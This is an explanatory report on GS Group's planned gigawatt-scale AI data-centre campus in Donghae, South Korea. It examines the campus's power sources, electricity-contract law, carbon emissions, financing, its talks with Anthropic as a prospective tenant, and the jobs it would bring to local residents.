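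The two sides announced no megawatts, dates or budget. GS did not sign the memorandum, which covers AI data centers in Gangwon generally. Kim writes that the province has "secured a favorable position" in obtaining large-scale power infrastructure, but the terms amount to little more than a promise to work together. The province can still help by speeding up permits and talking to residents along a cable route, whose objections often delay KEPCO's lines.

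Four weeks earlier, on 12 August, KEPCO signed an agreement to supply the planned semiconductor factories in Honam with 3 GW from 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO to Supply 3GW to 'Honam Semiconductor' from 2029*. KEPCO plans two substations for the factories and expects to eventually supply the region's industrial complexes with more than 6 GW. Donghae needs 1.2 GW by 2029 but has no comparable commitment. The Honam factories may also compete with Donghae for KEPCO's limited engineers, transformers and money.

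Less than six weeks before the groundbreaking, the national government was still examining how to secure the campus's power infrastructure. Ha Jung-woo of the National AI Strategy Committee visited LS Cable & System's high-voltage cable factory in Donghae in October, and officials reviewed the campus's progress, water supply and options for securing power infrastructure, Edaily reported on 20 October. The project will need high-voltage cable, but the visit did not result in an order.

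In a speech on 2 September, Ha argued that data centers need investment in power plants, transmission and distribution lines, and batteries at the same time, according to 최 (2026), in *[현장] 하정우, "AI 데이터센터는 토큰 공장"⋯소버린 AI '전력'까지 넓혔다*. Ha also wants to make measures that stabilize the local grid a condition of building a data center. If the government adopted that condition, GS might have to pay for batteries or other equipment in Donghae in addition to its own backup systems.

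### Who may sell electricity to whom

South Korean generators normally sell electricity through a central market to KEPCO, which sells it to users, according to *3자 PPA 고시 개정* (2023), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. GS can buy its electricity this way without any new rules, and this is the most likely option for the first block. GS would pay KEPCO's rate, and KEPCO would have to find the power.

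A power purchase agreement (PPA) lets a user buy electricity from a particular power plant instead. The electricity still flows through the grid, and the contract determines who pays whom. Meters record how much the plant produces and the user consumes each hour so that the parties can settle the difference.

Korean law allows such contracts only in certain cases, and the oldest exception is for renewable energy. Shin & Kim explained in 2022 that the plant must use sunlight, wind, water, the sea, underground heat or biomass and have a capacity of more than 1 MW, and that the user must be fairly large. GS's wind company already has a contract of this kind, a 25-year agreement to supply Naver from a wind farm in Yeongyang, North Gyeongsang Province, according to Asia Business Daily's *GS Wind Power Signs Onshore Wind PPA Supply Agreement with Naver*.

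Another exception covers special zones for "dispersed energy", which are meant to bring small generators and their customers together. Shin & Kim's *Korean Direct Power Transactions in Dispersed Energy Specialised Areas* (2024) explains that suppliers with plants in a zone may sell directly to users there. But the law generally counts only plants of up to 40 MW as dispersed energy, or up to 500 MW if they belong to a district energy scheme, such as one that also heats homes. GS's coal plant in Donghae has a capacity of 1,190 MW, which exceeds both limits.

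The Donghae campus appears to qualify for the exception in Article 16-5 of the Electric Utility Act. This exception covers plants in areas where transmission constraints prevent the best use of their capacity, and Korean newspapers call the resulting contract a "transmission-constraint PPA". The energy ministry's 2024 draft rule describes the buyer as a new facility next to the plant and does not restrict the fuel. The campus is a new facility in the same city as a coal plant whose output is limited by full transmission lines.

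The draft does not define how close "next to" is. A narrow definition would probably limit GS to its own plant. A wider one could let it buy power from the larger coal plants in Samcheok and Gangneung, which it would need in order to supply phase two this way.

It is less clear whether GS could sign such a contract today. The draft was to take effect on 7 August 2024 and left the remaining details to a later ministerial notice. 비즈한국's *Why Can't Korea Utilize 'PPAs' to Solve AI-Era Power Supply Needs?* reported from a January 2026 seminar that the law still restricted direct contracts to renewable energy. Article 16-5 is broader than that, but the report may describe the practice accurately. A data center official told the reporter that officials turn away companies seeking direct contracts in Gangwon because the necessary notices do not exist. This comment appears in a discussion of the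 special zones, but a contract with a constrained plant also depends on a notice. In September, 이 still considered it an open question whether such a contract could solve the campus's power problem.

On 8 January 2026, Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party introduced a bill that would let AI data centers outside the capital region buy electricity directly from generators, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Data Centers Should Be Attracted to Non-Metropolitan Regions*. An AI data center act followed in June, but the government's announcements about it have focused on permits and the grid impact assessment, so GS can't yet count on being allowed to buy power this way.

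### Who pays for the grid, and what happens when the plant stops

A large customer normally pays for the cables and switchgear that serve it alone. KEPCO pays for the shared network and recovers the cost from all its customers through their bills. Under a direct contract, the customer pays the generator for electricity and pays KEPCO separately to use its lines.

Asia Business Daily reported that Park Jong-bae, the Konkuk University professor who wants new data centers built outside the capital region, also wants these charges to be much lower there. This is reasonable up to a point, because a user beside a power plant doesn't need hundreds of kilometers of line. But the campus would still depend on the wider grid to keep its voltage steady and supply power when the plant failed. If phase one paid 10 won per kilowatt-hour too little for those services, KEPCO would have to recover about 74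 billion won a year from other customers.

비즈한국 describes this concern as a dispute over "cherry-picking", in which big data centers leave KEPCO for cheaper power and the public pays to maintain the grid. The ministry's draft rule tries to prevent this by barring contracts that put an unfair burden on other users or give any party an excessive gain or loss. That wording leaves a lot of room for argument, particularly in Donghae, where GS companies would be on both sides of the contract. The price would shift profit between the power station and the data center, so the regulator would have to decide what an independent buyer would have paid.

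The campus also needs electricity when the plant is not running. Coal units stop for weeks of planned maintenance and sometimes without warning. The draft requires the supplier, the Korea Power Exchange (which runs the electricity market) and KEPCO to share hourly generation and consumption figures. KEPCO could then calculate how much replacement power the campus had used. For direct sales in the special zones, a separate draft requires the user to sign a supply contract with KEPCO as well, as Shin & Kim noted. Donghae would need a similar arrangement.

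Replacement power should be available if one of GS's 595 MW units fails, even when the east coast is sending as much power as it can over the mountains. The campus would keep drawing power, so about 595 MW less would flow toward Seoul, and plants elsewhere would increase their output to make up the difference. The price is a harder question, because KEPCO has to keep capacity ready for a customer that may use it for only a few weeks a year, and it will want a standby charge that covers the cost. If the charge is high, much of the saving from the direct contract disappears.

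GS could reduce its need for standby power by using less electricity when supply is short. *Financial News* discussed this option, known as demand response, in *From Trump–Chey Tae-won 'data center + power plant' push to Korea's special act* (2026). A data center operator could pause a training run for a few hours. Chatbot requests are harder to delay because customers are waiting for answers, so the amount GS could cut would depend on what its tenants were running.

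### Could the Bukpyeong coal plant supply the campus?

GS Donghae Electric Power's Bukpyeong plant opened in 2017 and has two 595 MW coal-fired units. The directory Baxtel says the data center will draw electricity "directly" from the plant. However, Baxtel's timetable for the campus is out of date, and neither GS, KEPCO nor the regulator has confirmed its claim about the power source. A contract between the two GS companies would make commercial sense, but neither has announced one.

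The Bukpyeong plant is large enough for the first block and nearly large enough for phase one. A coal plant uses about 6% of its output to run its own pumps, fans and pollution controls, so Bukpyeong has about 1,120 MW to sell. If maintenance and breakdowns take 15% of the year, it can deliver at most 1,120 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.85, or about 8.3 TWh a year. The table compares this with demand at 70% load.

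| | First block | Phase one | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 70 MW | 840 MW | 1,680 MW |
| Yearly demand | 0.6 TWh | 7.4 TWh | 14.7 TWh |
| Share of the most Bukpyeong could deliver | 7% | 88% | 176% |

The 70% assumption may be slightly low. The Korea Energy Economics Institute, a government-funded research body, expects 18.4 GW of AI data centers to use 121 TWh a year, according to ZDNet Korea. That is 75% of what they would use at full load.

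The yearly totals overstate how well Bukpyeong's supply matches phase one's demand. At full load, phase one would draw 1,200 MW, slightly more than both of the plant's units can deliver. With one unit down for maintenance, Bukpyeong could supply about 560 MW, two thirds of phase one's average demand. GS would have to buy the rest from KEPCO or another plant.

The first block, by contrast, is too small to keep a coal unit running. A coal unit usually can't run steadily below about 40% of its capacity, or roughly 240 MW at Bukpyeong. The first block would use less than half of that, so the plant would have to sell most of the unit's output elsewhere. When the lines to Seoul are full, the campus alone would not justify starting the unit.

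Bukpyeong also sells electricity elsewhere, about 2.9 TWh a year after its own use if it currently runs at 30% of capacity. Those sales and phase one would together require more than 10 TWh a year, about a quarter more than the plant can deliver. GS could redirect the electricity it already sells to the campus, which would free room on the transmission lines for other coal plants on the coast. In practice, phase one would therefore rely on several plants, even if Bukpyeong were the only plant in the contract.

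Phase two would double the demand, and Bukpyeong has no spare capacity to meet it. The other large coal plants in Gangneung, Donghae and Samcheok have a combined capacity of about 6.2 GW, so they could generate enough while the coast's transmission lines remain constrained. But GS would have to buy the electricity from competitors or KEPCO, and at least some of it would have to pass through parts of the network that KEPCO has not yet expanded.

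### The planned end of coal power

The government wants to end coal power by 2040. This requires closing 21 units early, and officials are considering keeping up to ten as emergency reserves, the Electronic Times reported in September. Coal plants normally run for about 30 years, so Bukpyeong would otherwise stay open until 2047 and is probably among the 21.

If phase one opens in 2029 and coal power ends in 2040, Bukpyeong could supply the data center for about 11 years. A tenant's lease could run longer, so GS might have to replace its main source of electricity partway through. GS could sign a contract for coal power that ends before 2040 and promise the tenant another source afterward, but the price of that later supply would be hard to set now.

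The reserve proposal would not solve this problem, because a data center needs power every hour. The government would keep reserve plants, which it calls "security power sources," for emergencies such as a long windless period or a failure elsewhere. If Bukpyeong continued to supply the campus every day after 2040, it would be operating as an ordinary coal plant rather than a reserve.

A large customer could still affect the decision to close the plant. The owner of an idle plant has little to lose from early closure, especially if the government offers compensation, but a profitable contract with a data center next door would give the owner much more reason to resist. That risk would be lower if the contract ended by 2040 and could not be renewed.

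The new high-voltage line from the east coast to the capital region raises a legal question much sooner. Article 16-5 covers plants held back by transmission limits, and Bukpyeong may no longer be one of them once the line opens. The draft rule does not specify whether a direct contract could continue then. A lender or tenant would want to know before relying on such a contract for more than the first year or two.

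### How much carbon dioxide would phase one cause?

The main environmental objection is that the campus would make coal plants run more just as South Korea is trying to close them. The possible emissions are easy to estimate. Burning bituminous coal releases about 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat, according to the standard factor from the United Nations climate panel. One megawatt-hour of electricity equals 3.6 gigajoules, and a modern coal plant turns about 40% of its heat into electricity. The calculation for phase one at 70% load is:

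- Heat needed per megawatt-hour: 3.6 ÷ 0.40 = 9 gigajoules
- Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour: 9 × 94.6 = 851 kilograms, or about 0.85 metric tons
- Electricity per year: 1,200 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 = 7.36 million megawatt-hours
- Carbon dioxide per year: 7.36 million × 0.85 = about 6.3 million metric tons

The total would be about 8.9 million tons at full load all year. The first block would cause about 0.5 million tons at 70% load, and the whole campus 12.5 million.

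South Korea emits roughly 690 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Its emissions fell by only 0.9% in 2025, while power-sector emissions rose by 0.2%, according to the Electronic Times. Running phase one of the data center on coal would add about 0.9% to the national total, enough to cancel the 2025 reduction.

GS and the government can reply that the plants already exist and stand idle. This is a good economic argument, because the country has paid for the plants and gets little use from them. But it is weak on climate, because an idle coal plant emits almost nothing and would burn more coal to supply a new customer next door.

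Buying the same electricity from KEPCO would not change this while the lines are full. The coast's spare capacity is mostly coal, so each extra megawatt-hour of demand in Donghae at those times makes a coal plant on the coast generate one more, regardless of the source named in the contract.

If the same campus were built near Seoul, it would mostly cause gas plants to run more. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.37 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so phase one would cause about 2.7 million tons of emissions a year there. Building in Donghae therefore adds roughly 3.6 million tons a year for as long as the coast's surplus electricity comes from coal and can't reach other users. Counting leaks of natural gas, which is mostly methane, would narrow the difference somewhat.

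Once the new line opens, the campus would be using power that could have gone to Seoul, where a gas plant would often have to replace it. The campus's additional emissions would then be closer to 2.7 million tons than 6.3 million. If the line opens before phase one is full, the worst case may be brief, but further delays would prolong it.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has very low emissions and runs day and night, and the Hanul reactors are on the same coast. South Korean law does not yet provide a general way for a nuclear operator to sell electricity directly to a data center. On 27 July, Ko Dong-jin, a People Power Party lawmaker and former chief executive of Samsung Electronics, introduced a bill to allow such sales to chip, AI and other advanced companies (신, 2026, *고동진 의원 "원전 PPA 허용"…반도체·AI 기업 전력공급 지원법 발의*). *A Study on a Korea-Specific Nuclear PPA Model* (2026), from the state's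 nuclear research institute, examines foreign examples and proposes a Korean version of these contracts.

A contract with the existing reactors would let GS report lower emissions, but the country would emit about as much as before. GS would be buying electricity that other people now use, and coal or gas plants would generate more to replace it.

비즈한국 cites American companies as models, but two of its examples differ in whether they add new power. Microsoft's 2024 contract supports the restart of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which adds low-carbon electricity to the grid. Amazon bought a data center beside a nuclear plant that was already running, so its purchase mostly changed who used the power.

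Two more reactors at Hanul are due in the early 2030s, by which time GS plans to have opened the whole campus. The government also plans two further large reactors and a small modular reactor, according to Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, but these are unlikely to run before the second half of the 2030s. Nuclear power could therefore replace coal in Donghae around the time the government wants to end coal power, but it can't supply the extra electricity that phase one needs in 2029.

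### Renewable energy

GS can already legally sign direct contracts for wind and solar power, but getting enough power this way would be difficult. GS is building a wind farm for Naver that should supply about 180 gigawatt-hours a year from 2028, under what Asia Business Daily reported was the country's largest direct contract for onshore wind. At 70% load, phase one would need the output of about 41 such farms. The first block would need between three and four, which is a realistic target for a group that develops wind power.

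New wind and solar farms near Donghae would have trouble connecting to the grid. Shin & Kim reported that KEPCO classified 25 substations on the east coast as full in 2024. New plants must wait until the date KEPCO has published to connect to one of these substations, and KEPCO may regularly order them to reduce their output once connected. The campus could ease the problem by using some of the electricity locally, but the developer would still need a connection at the right substation.

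The national figures also suggest a shortage. The government wants 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030. The Korea Energy Economics Institute expects this to produce about 150 TWh a year, while the megaprojects would add 260 TWh of demand, according to ZDNet Korea. The gap in 2030 will be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the data centers won't reach their planned capacity until 2035 and the chip factories until 2041. But South Korea also wants to use much of its new renewable power to replace coal and gas, so not all of it will be available to the megaprojects.

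At the institute's average output, GS would need about 4.9 GW of wind and solar capacity to match phase one's yearly use. It would still need other power on calm nights, and most of the capacity in the national target is solar, which generates nothing at night. Batteries can move electricity from midday to the evening, but covering several dark, windless days would be very expensive. Cho Dae-geun, who advised the January forum on power contracts, proposed combining renewable energy with other carbon-free sources, Asia Business Daily reported. This mix would suit a data center better than wind or solar alone, but it would be limited by the same shortage of new nuclear power before 2030.

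The demand forecast is also disputed. At the August forum where the institute presented its figures, Sung Won-ki, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked whether planners were overestimating demand because of AI and chips. Lim Jae-min of the Energy Transition Forum, a research and advocacy group, argued that the government should first ask which demand is necessary. If companies build only part of the 18.4 GW, renewable energy could cover a much larger share of the demand. The simplest way to reduce the coal problem at Donghae would be to delay the later stages until GS had signed contracts for new low-carbon power.

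### Gas

Gas plants are quicker to build than reactors and can run at any hour. In early December, Vistra, Diamondback Energy and other American companies announced a 486 MW system of gas plants and batteries for data centers in Texas, iNews24 reported. They plan to start it in the last quarter of 2027, while the grid connection would come in 2029 at the earliest. The earlier start can justify the cost of a separate power plant because the data centers' processors lose value quickly.

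GS has less reason to copy this at Donghae, because it would be building a gas plant near idle coal units. Gas would cut phase one's emissions from 6.3 million to about 2.7 million tons a year, but GS would pay for the new plant and imported fuel. It would still want a grid connection in case the gas plant failed.

Converting the coal plant might make more sense later. Chang and colleagues report that the government already wants to convert aging coal plants to gas, hydrogen or combined heat and power. Bukpyeong is younger, and its owner has had little chance to recover the investment while the transmission lines are full. But the site has a grid connection and trained staff, and by 2030 it may have a very large customer nearby. Converting the plant in the 2030s would let GS keep all three, although a gas plant built then could still be running in the 2060s, after South Korea's 2050 deadline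 for carbon neutrality.

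## What will the campus cost, who will pay and who will use it?

GS has a financing plan for phase one's buildings, but it has not committed to buying the processors and memory that make up most of the project's cost. It probably expects its tenants to buy them, but it has not announced any tenants.

### The three cost figures

News reports put the cost at 15, 30 or 120 trillion won, depending on what they include. 장 gives 15 trillion for phase one's facilities, 30 trillion for both phases' facilities, and up to 120 trillion once GS or its customers add GPUs, memory and similar equipment. 유's headline puts 120 trillion won next to "1.2GW", so readers could easily mistake that figure for the cost of phase one. If the equipment cost splits evenly between the phases, phase one would cost 60 trillion won, including facilities and equipment.

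| | Phase one | Whole campus | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | 15 trillion won ($11.3 billion) | 30 trillion won ($22.6 billion) | 12.5 trillion won ($9.4 billion) |
| Processors, memory and similar equipment | No separate figure | Up to 90 trillion won ($67.7 billion) | 37.5 trillion won ($28.2 billion) |
| Total | No separate figure | Up to 120 trillion won ($90.2 billion) | 50 trillion won ($37.6 billion) |

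The table converts at 1,330 won to the dollar, close to the rate implied by the $11.3 billion figure in 界面's *Anthropic据悉洽谈租赁韩国GS集团的AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news report. In July, w.media converted the 30 trillion won to $19.9 billion, at about 1,510 won to the dollar. The exchange rate matters more for the processors than for the buildings, because NVIDIA prices its products in dollars. At July's rate, $67.7 billion of equipment would cost 102 trillion won instead of 90 trillion.

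The campus could cost more than the 120 trillion won total. If it holds about a million processors, 90 trillion won allows about $68,000 for each, including its share of memory and other hardware. Brookfield is to provide $9 billion of computing equipment for Naver's data center in Sejong, according to *네이버의 AI Factory 사업 추진계획 및 유상증자 발표* (2026), a note from the rating agency Korea Ratings (한국기업평가). If that pays for the roughly 100,000 processors Naver plans, the price is $90,000 each. A million at that price would cost 120 trillion won, not including the buildings to house them.

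### Costs elsewhere

GS's total of $37.6 billion per gigawatt is low by international standards. In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for NVIDIA's own products. OpenAI expects to need up to $500 billion of debt for a planned 10 GW data center in Ohio, or up to $50 billion per gigawatt. The cost of the National AI Computing Center in Haenam is closer to GS's figure, at 2 to 2.5 trillion won for 40 MW, or 50 to 62.5 trillion won per gigawatt.

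Part of the gap may come from how GS counts gigawatts. If 2.4 GW is the grid intake and the computers use 64% of it, as at the Yongin data center, the estimated cost rises to about $59 billion per gigawatt of IT load, which is within Huang's range. GS's estimate is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that building in Donghae is cheaper.

### Financing phase one

GS set out its financing plan in a regulatory filing in September. According to 김, GS will use project finance, with equity covering 20% of the cost. For phase one, that means 3 trillion won of equity from GS and any partners, and 12 trillion won of loans. GS has said the equity share may change as the project progresses, Voltgrid News reported.

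In project finance, the developer sets up a separate company that owns the site and borrows the money. Lenders usually release the loan in stages as construction advances, and the company repays it from the project's income. If that income falls short, the lenders can take over the site but have little or no claim on the developer's other businesses. They therefore study the project's contracts more closely than the developer's balance sheet.

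Korean lenders often ask the builder for a completion guarantee as well. If the builder then misses the deadline, it may have to take on some or all of the debt. GS has not announced the loan terms, but a guarantee from GS E&C would put part of the risk back on a GS company.

An example shows how much rent the loan would require. Suppose the project borrows 12 trillion won at 6% interest and repays it in equal yearly payments over 15 years:

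- Yearly payment to lenders: about 1.24 trillion won
- Income needed after running costs, if lenders want a 30% safety margin: about 1.6 trillion won
- Income needed per megawatt of the 1.2 GW: about 1.3 billion won, or $1 million a year

A half-empty site would earn about 0.8 trillion won a year at that rent, about 0.4 trillion less than its payments. A higher interest rate would widen the shortfall.

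GS doesn't need all the money at once. At phase one's average cost per megawatt, the first 100 MW would cost 1.25 trillion won, of which GS would provide 250 billion. The first 100 MW will probably cost more than that, because it needs roads, cables and other works that later blocks will share.

### What GS can afford

Providing 3 trillion won would strain the finances of GS Holdings, the group's listed holding company. In June 2026 it had 1.61 trillion won in cash and 14.9 trillion won of net debt, according to *GS Holdings Corp. (078930) Stock Forecast & Analysis*, a page from the financial data service Alpha Lenz. Annual revenue was 25.2 trillion won, with an operating margin of 11.66%.

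| GS Holdings | Amount | Compared with phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1.61 trillion won | Equity is 1.9 times as much |
| Yearly operating profit | About 2.9 trillion won | Equity is about one year's profit |
| Net debt | 14.9 trillion won | Project loans would add 81% if GS had to count them as its own |
| Stock market value, 1 December | About 7.2 trillion won | Equity is about 41% of it |

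The market value in the table is the share price on 1 December multiplied by the 94.68 million shares listed in Stock Analysis' *GS Holdings Statistics*.

Operating profit overstates what GS can spend, because GS still has to pay interest, tax and dividends, and outside investors own parts of its subsidiaries. The American oil company Chevron, for example, owns half of GS Caltex, so GS receives only its share of the refiner's dividends. Alpha Lenz's price-to-earnings ratio implies that the annual profit attributable to GS Holdings' shareholders was about 0.8 trillion won. If GS paid the 3 trillion won in equal parts over three years, it would need 1 trillion won a year, which is more than that profit.

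Profits are rising, however. In August, a brokerage analyst quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"Strong Results and New Business Potential" GS Target Price Raised* expected record results and argued that it was time for GS to invest its earnings. Heungkuk Securities raised its target price for the shares by 40% that month, citing higher profit forecasts for 2026 and 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *GS Focused on AI Business Capabilities, Target Price Raised*. Oil refining profits rise and fall sharply, so two good years do not guarantee the money for a project that runs to 2030.

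SK Telecom is the closest guide to how rating agencies might see the plan. It needs nearly 1.5 trillion won for AI data centers and chips, half of GS's planned equity for phase one. NICE Investors Service expected little effect on SK Telecom's credit because it generates a lot of cash and is investing in stages, according to Financial News' *SK Telecom to Invest 1.5 Trillion Won in AI* (2026). GS is also building in stages, but it is investing more and already has considerable debt. Phase two would require another 3 trillion won in equity on the same terms.

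GS could pay less by bringing in partners. Naver is raising 1.48 trillion won by selling new shares to NVIDIA, according to Korea Ratings. A similar sum would cover about half the equity for phase one in Donghae, but GS would have to share profits and control.

### Renting space or selling computing

GS could rent powered, cooled space to tenants who install their own machines, or it could buy processors and sell computing by the hour. Everything it has announced suggests that it will rent out space. On 2 July, *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대* (박, 2026) described the 30 trillion won as direct investment and the 120 trillion as the total, which implies that other companies would pay for the machines.

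Renting is also how most Korean data centers make money. In a March 2026 presentation, the accounting firm Samil PwC explained that tenants own the servers, storage and network equipment, while the operator owns the power supply, batteries, generators and cooling. Operators increasingly design buildings around one customer's needs, which can bring in a large tenant early but makes the building harder to rent to anyone else.

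Selling computing brings in much more money but requires much more investment. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay the British cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Signs 6.2 Trillion Won AIDC Deal* (2026). The headline's conversion is wrong, but the article gives the correct figure of 62 trillion won. The deal works out to about $16 million per megawatt a year, 16 times the income in the Donghae loan example. Such a high price almost certainly includes processors. To earn that much, GS or its partners would have to spend up to 90 trillion won on equipment, more than 12 times GS Holdings' market value.

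An outside investor could also buy the machines, as Brookfield plans to do for Naver, and lease them to the company that uses them. GS would still be the landlord. GS is also considering joint ventures with its tenants to own and operate the data center, 界面 reported. A tenant that invested its own money would have more reason to stay but could also expect lower rent.

### The talks with Anthropic

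At the groundbreaking, GS named no tenant, processor supplier or lender. Two days later, the Korea Economic Daily reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, was negotiating to become the main tenant. The newspaper cited investment-banking sources. Voltgrid News noted that neither company had confirmed the talks.

The Korea Economic Daily described the talks as close to a contract and covering the terms for moving in, with a period of exclusive negotiation. Reports differ on whether the two sides have signed a letter of intent. On 1 December, *GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑* (윤, 2026) reported that the negotiations had reached that stage. The Korea Economic Daily also reported this in an earlier version of its article, but later wrote only that the sides were close to signing. A letter of intent normally leaves both sides free not to sign the lease.

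No report gives the capacity Anthropic would take, the rent, the length of the lease or a start date. If Anthropic leased the first 100 MW, GS would still need customers for the other 92% of phase one.

Anthropic is a plausible tenant. Financial News reported that by late August it had committed about $315 billion in 2026 to secure more than 6 GW of capacity under contracts of six to ten years. The Korea Economic Daily reported that Anthropic also wants to contract for data center space and GPUs itself instead of relying on the three big cloud companies. This would suit a landlord that doesn't own processors.

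But Anthropic has alternatives, including in South Korea, where it reportedly considered the inland city of Gumi first. In July, South Korea's science ministry announced that SK Group would work with Anthropic on investing in a gigawatt-class data center in the country, according to 东方财富网's *SK集团将与Anthropic就韩国一个千兆瓦级人工智能数据中心项目进行投资合作* (2026). In the autumn, Voltgrid News reported talks about sites in Edmonton, Canada, and at power plants in Japan. Anthropic may want several of these sites, but having a choice puts it in a strong position to negotiate the rent.

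GS has hired the American bank JPMorgan to find tenants and Samil PwC to review whether the project is viable. It wants other large technology companies as tenants, as well as Anthropic. SK, by contrast, had Amazon as a partner in Ulsan before construction began, as IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center* reported.

Investors welcomed the news about Anthropic. GS shares rose 6.85% to 76,400 won in early trading on 1 December, adding about 460 billion won to the company's market value. Cho Jung-hyun, an analyst at IBK Securities, said a completed deal would make it clearer how GS could fund the later blocks. Cho also thought forecasts of GS E&C's sales in 2027 and 2028 were more likely to rise.

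### The case for building

GS's best argument is that sites with enough power are scarce. An AI company can order processors faster than a utility can build a transmission line, so it may pay well for a site that is ready to use. GS has a plot, a construction company and experience with large power plants. The group operates 6.1 GW of generating capacity, according to the Korea Economic Daily. If it can open the first 100 MW on time in 2028, few Korean competitors will be able to show customers anything comparable. The argument is weaker for the rest of the campus, whose power supply is still uncertain.

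GS also needs a new source of growth. Alpha Lenz shows GS's revenue and operating profit shrinking over three years, and investors value GS at less than half its book value (the accounting value of its assets minus its debts). A long lease to a major AI company would bring in steadier income than oil refining.

The project should bring GS E&C construction work before the data center earns any rent. According to Asia Business Daily's *GS Engineering & Construction Equipped with Housing, Data Centers, and Nuclear Power*, Daishin Securities raised its target price for GS E&C from 36,000 to 44,000 won on 19 August, though its earnings forecasts did not yet include any Donghae orders. GS E&C is not a subsidiary of GS Holdings, so shareholders in the holding company do not automatically share its construction profits. The price GS AI Infrastructure pays GS E&C therefore matters to them.

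### Who would bear the losses

GS would lose its money before its lenders lost any of theirs. If it finished phase one for 15 trillion won but could sell it for only 9 trillion, the 3 trillion won of equity would be gone and lenders would recover 9 trillion of their 12 trillion. GS can limit this risk by waiting for a lease before it starts each block, but the government's wish for speed and GS's own 2029 target give it reasons not to wait.

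If the tenant buys the processors, their rapid aging is mainly the tenant's problem. A three-year-old chip that still works can cost much more to run than newer ones. GS would face the problem when the lease ends, because newer machines may need different power and cooling systems. In the loan example, about 8.4 trillion of the 12 trillion won would remain unpaid after six years, the length of Anthropic's contract with Nscale, and 5.2 trillion after ten. Lenders will therefore want a longer lease, faster repayment or a larger contribution from GS.

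They will also want to know how financially strong the tenant is. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that the six largest cloud companies will spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. These companies are relying more on debt, leases and guarantees. Even with a signed lease, payment therefore depends partly on whether the tenant can keep raising money.

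Raising the money became harder in the autumn of 2026. AI shares fell sharply in November as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, Reuters reported. The rating agency Korea Investors Service had warned at a seminar in September that AI construction relied heavily on outside funding, according to *"Financialization" of AI Infrastructure Investment* (Lee, 2026). The agency expected a shortage of credit to hit demand for memory chips directly. In such a shortage, South Korea could lose chip exports and tax revenue while GS struggled to borrow.

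KEPCO's main risk is building too much. If it expands the local grid for 1.2 GW and GS stops at 100 MW, its other customers will pay for capacity that nobody uses. KEPCO could protect them by asking GS for a deposit or a minimum yearly payment.

Taxpayers could pay part of the cost even if the project succeeds. The tax deduction for strategic technologies could be worth up to three quarters of the planned equity in phase one (2.25 trillion won), if GS has enough taxable profit to use it. The public would also share the lenders' risk if a state institution such as the Korea Development Bank joined the loan.

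Gangwon has not announced a guarantee for GS's loans in Donghae. An earlier guarantee by the province unsettled the national credit market in 2022. Gangwon had guaranteed about 205 billion won of debt owed by the developer of the Legoland theme park in Chuncheon, and that September its then governor announced that the province would seek court protection for the developer. Investors began to doubt other local governments' guarantees, borrowing costs jumped across the country, and the national government had to promise more than 50 trillion won to support the credit market. Gangwon repaid the debt that December.

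## What would Donghae's residents gain and bear?

Donghae's residents can expect three years of construction work, a few hundred lasting jobs at the site and some extra tax revenue. They would also live near equipment that makes noise and heat around the clock and, depending on the cooling system, may need a lot of water. Mayor Lee Jeong-hak told reporters in July that a company's arrival is not a success unless it brings citizens good jobs, Herald Business reported. The mayor also said the city was not hoping for a huge data center with no link to the local economy.

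### Construction work

GS gives a cumulative figure of 70,000 construction workers for phase one but has not said whether it counts days, months or years of work. The schedule of about 37 months, or roughly 925 working days, helps narrow down which unit GS used.

| If each of the 70,000 stands for | Average number on site |
|---|---|
| One day's work | 76 |
| One month's work | 1,900 |
| One year's work | 22,700 |

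The middle reading, 1,900 workers, is the most plausible, because 76 people could not build a 15 trillion won campus in three years and 22,700 would equal a quarter of the city's population. If 1,900 workers each spent 50,000 won a day on a room and meals, local businesses would take in 95 million won a day. According to 배, the province and GS plan to encourage the workers to use Donghae's shops and lodgings. The same demand could push up rents and leave fewer rooms for summer visitors, and it would end when the workers left.

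### Lasting jobs

GS estimates that operating the data center will create about 1,000 direct and indirect jobs, while Governor Woo said in August that 300 to 2,000 people would work at the site, Herald Business reported. The number of direct jobs may be closer to the low end of Woo's range. In Virginia, about 29% of the jobs created by running data centers were direct. At that ratio, about 290 of GS's 1,000 jobs would be direct.

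The table divides investment by jobs. It uses 1,330 won to the dollar and, for Donghae, only the cost of buildings, power and cooling.

| Project or period | Jobs counted | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|
| Donghae phase one | 1,000 direct and indirect, forecast | 15 billion won |
| Two data centers in Busan | 300 direct, forecast | 6 billion won |
| Microsoft in Virginia, 2010 | 50, announced | 13 billion won |
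| Virginia data centers since 1990 | Permanent jobs | 17 billion won |
| Virginia data centers, 2020–2025 | Permanent jobs | 72 billion won |

The Busan forecast comes from Busan City's *Busan Signs MOU with IGIS Asset Management Co., Ltd* (2025), and the American figures from 손. The last two rows are calculations by Food & Water Watch, an American campaign group, which put the investment per job in other industries at only $322,000. If only 290 of the Donghae jobs are direct, each would require about 50 billion won of investment, so GS's forecast would be in line with the American figures. In Chile, the news site Rest of World found at most 1,547 full-time workers at 17 data centers, or about 90 at each. People there said many of the jobs were in security and cleaning.

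GS and its tenants would pay the high cost per job, so it is not in itself a loss to residents. Woo argues that filling empty industrial land is already a gain. This is reasonable as long as no other employer wants the plot, though a factory of the same size would probably employ more people. Woo also expects related companies to follow. In July, the city said it still had to discuss with GS the job numbers and plans for attracting those companies.

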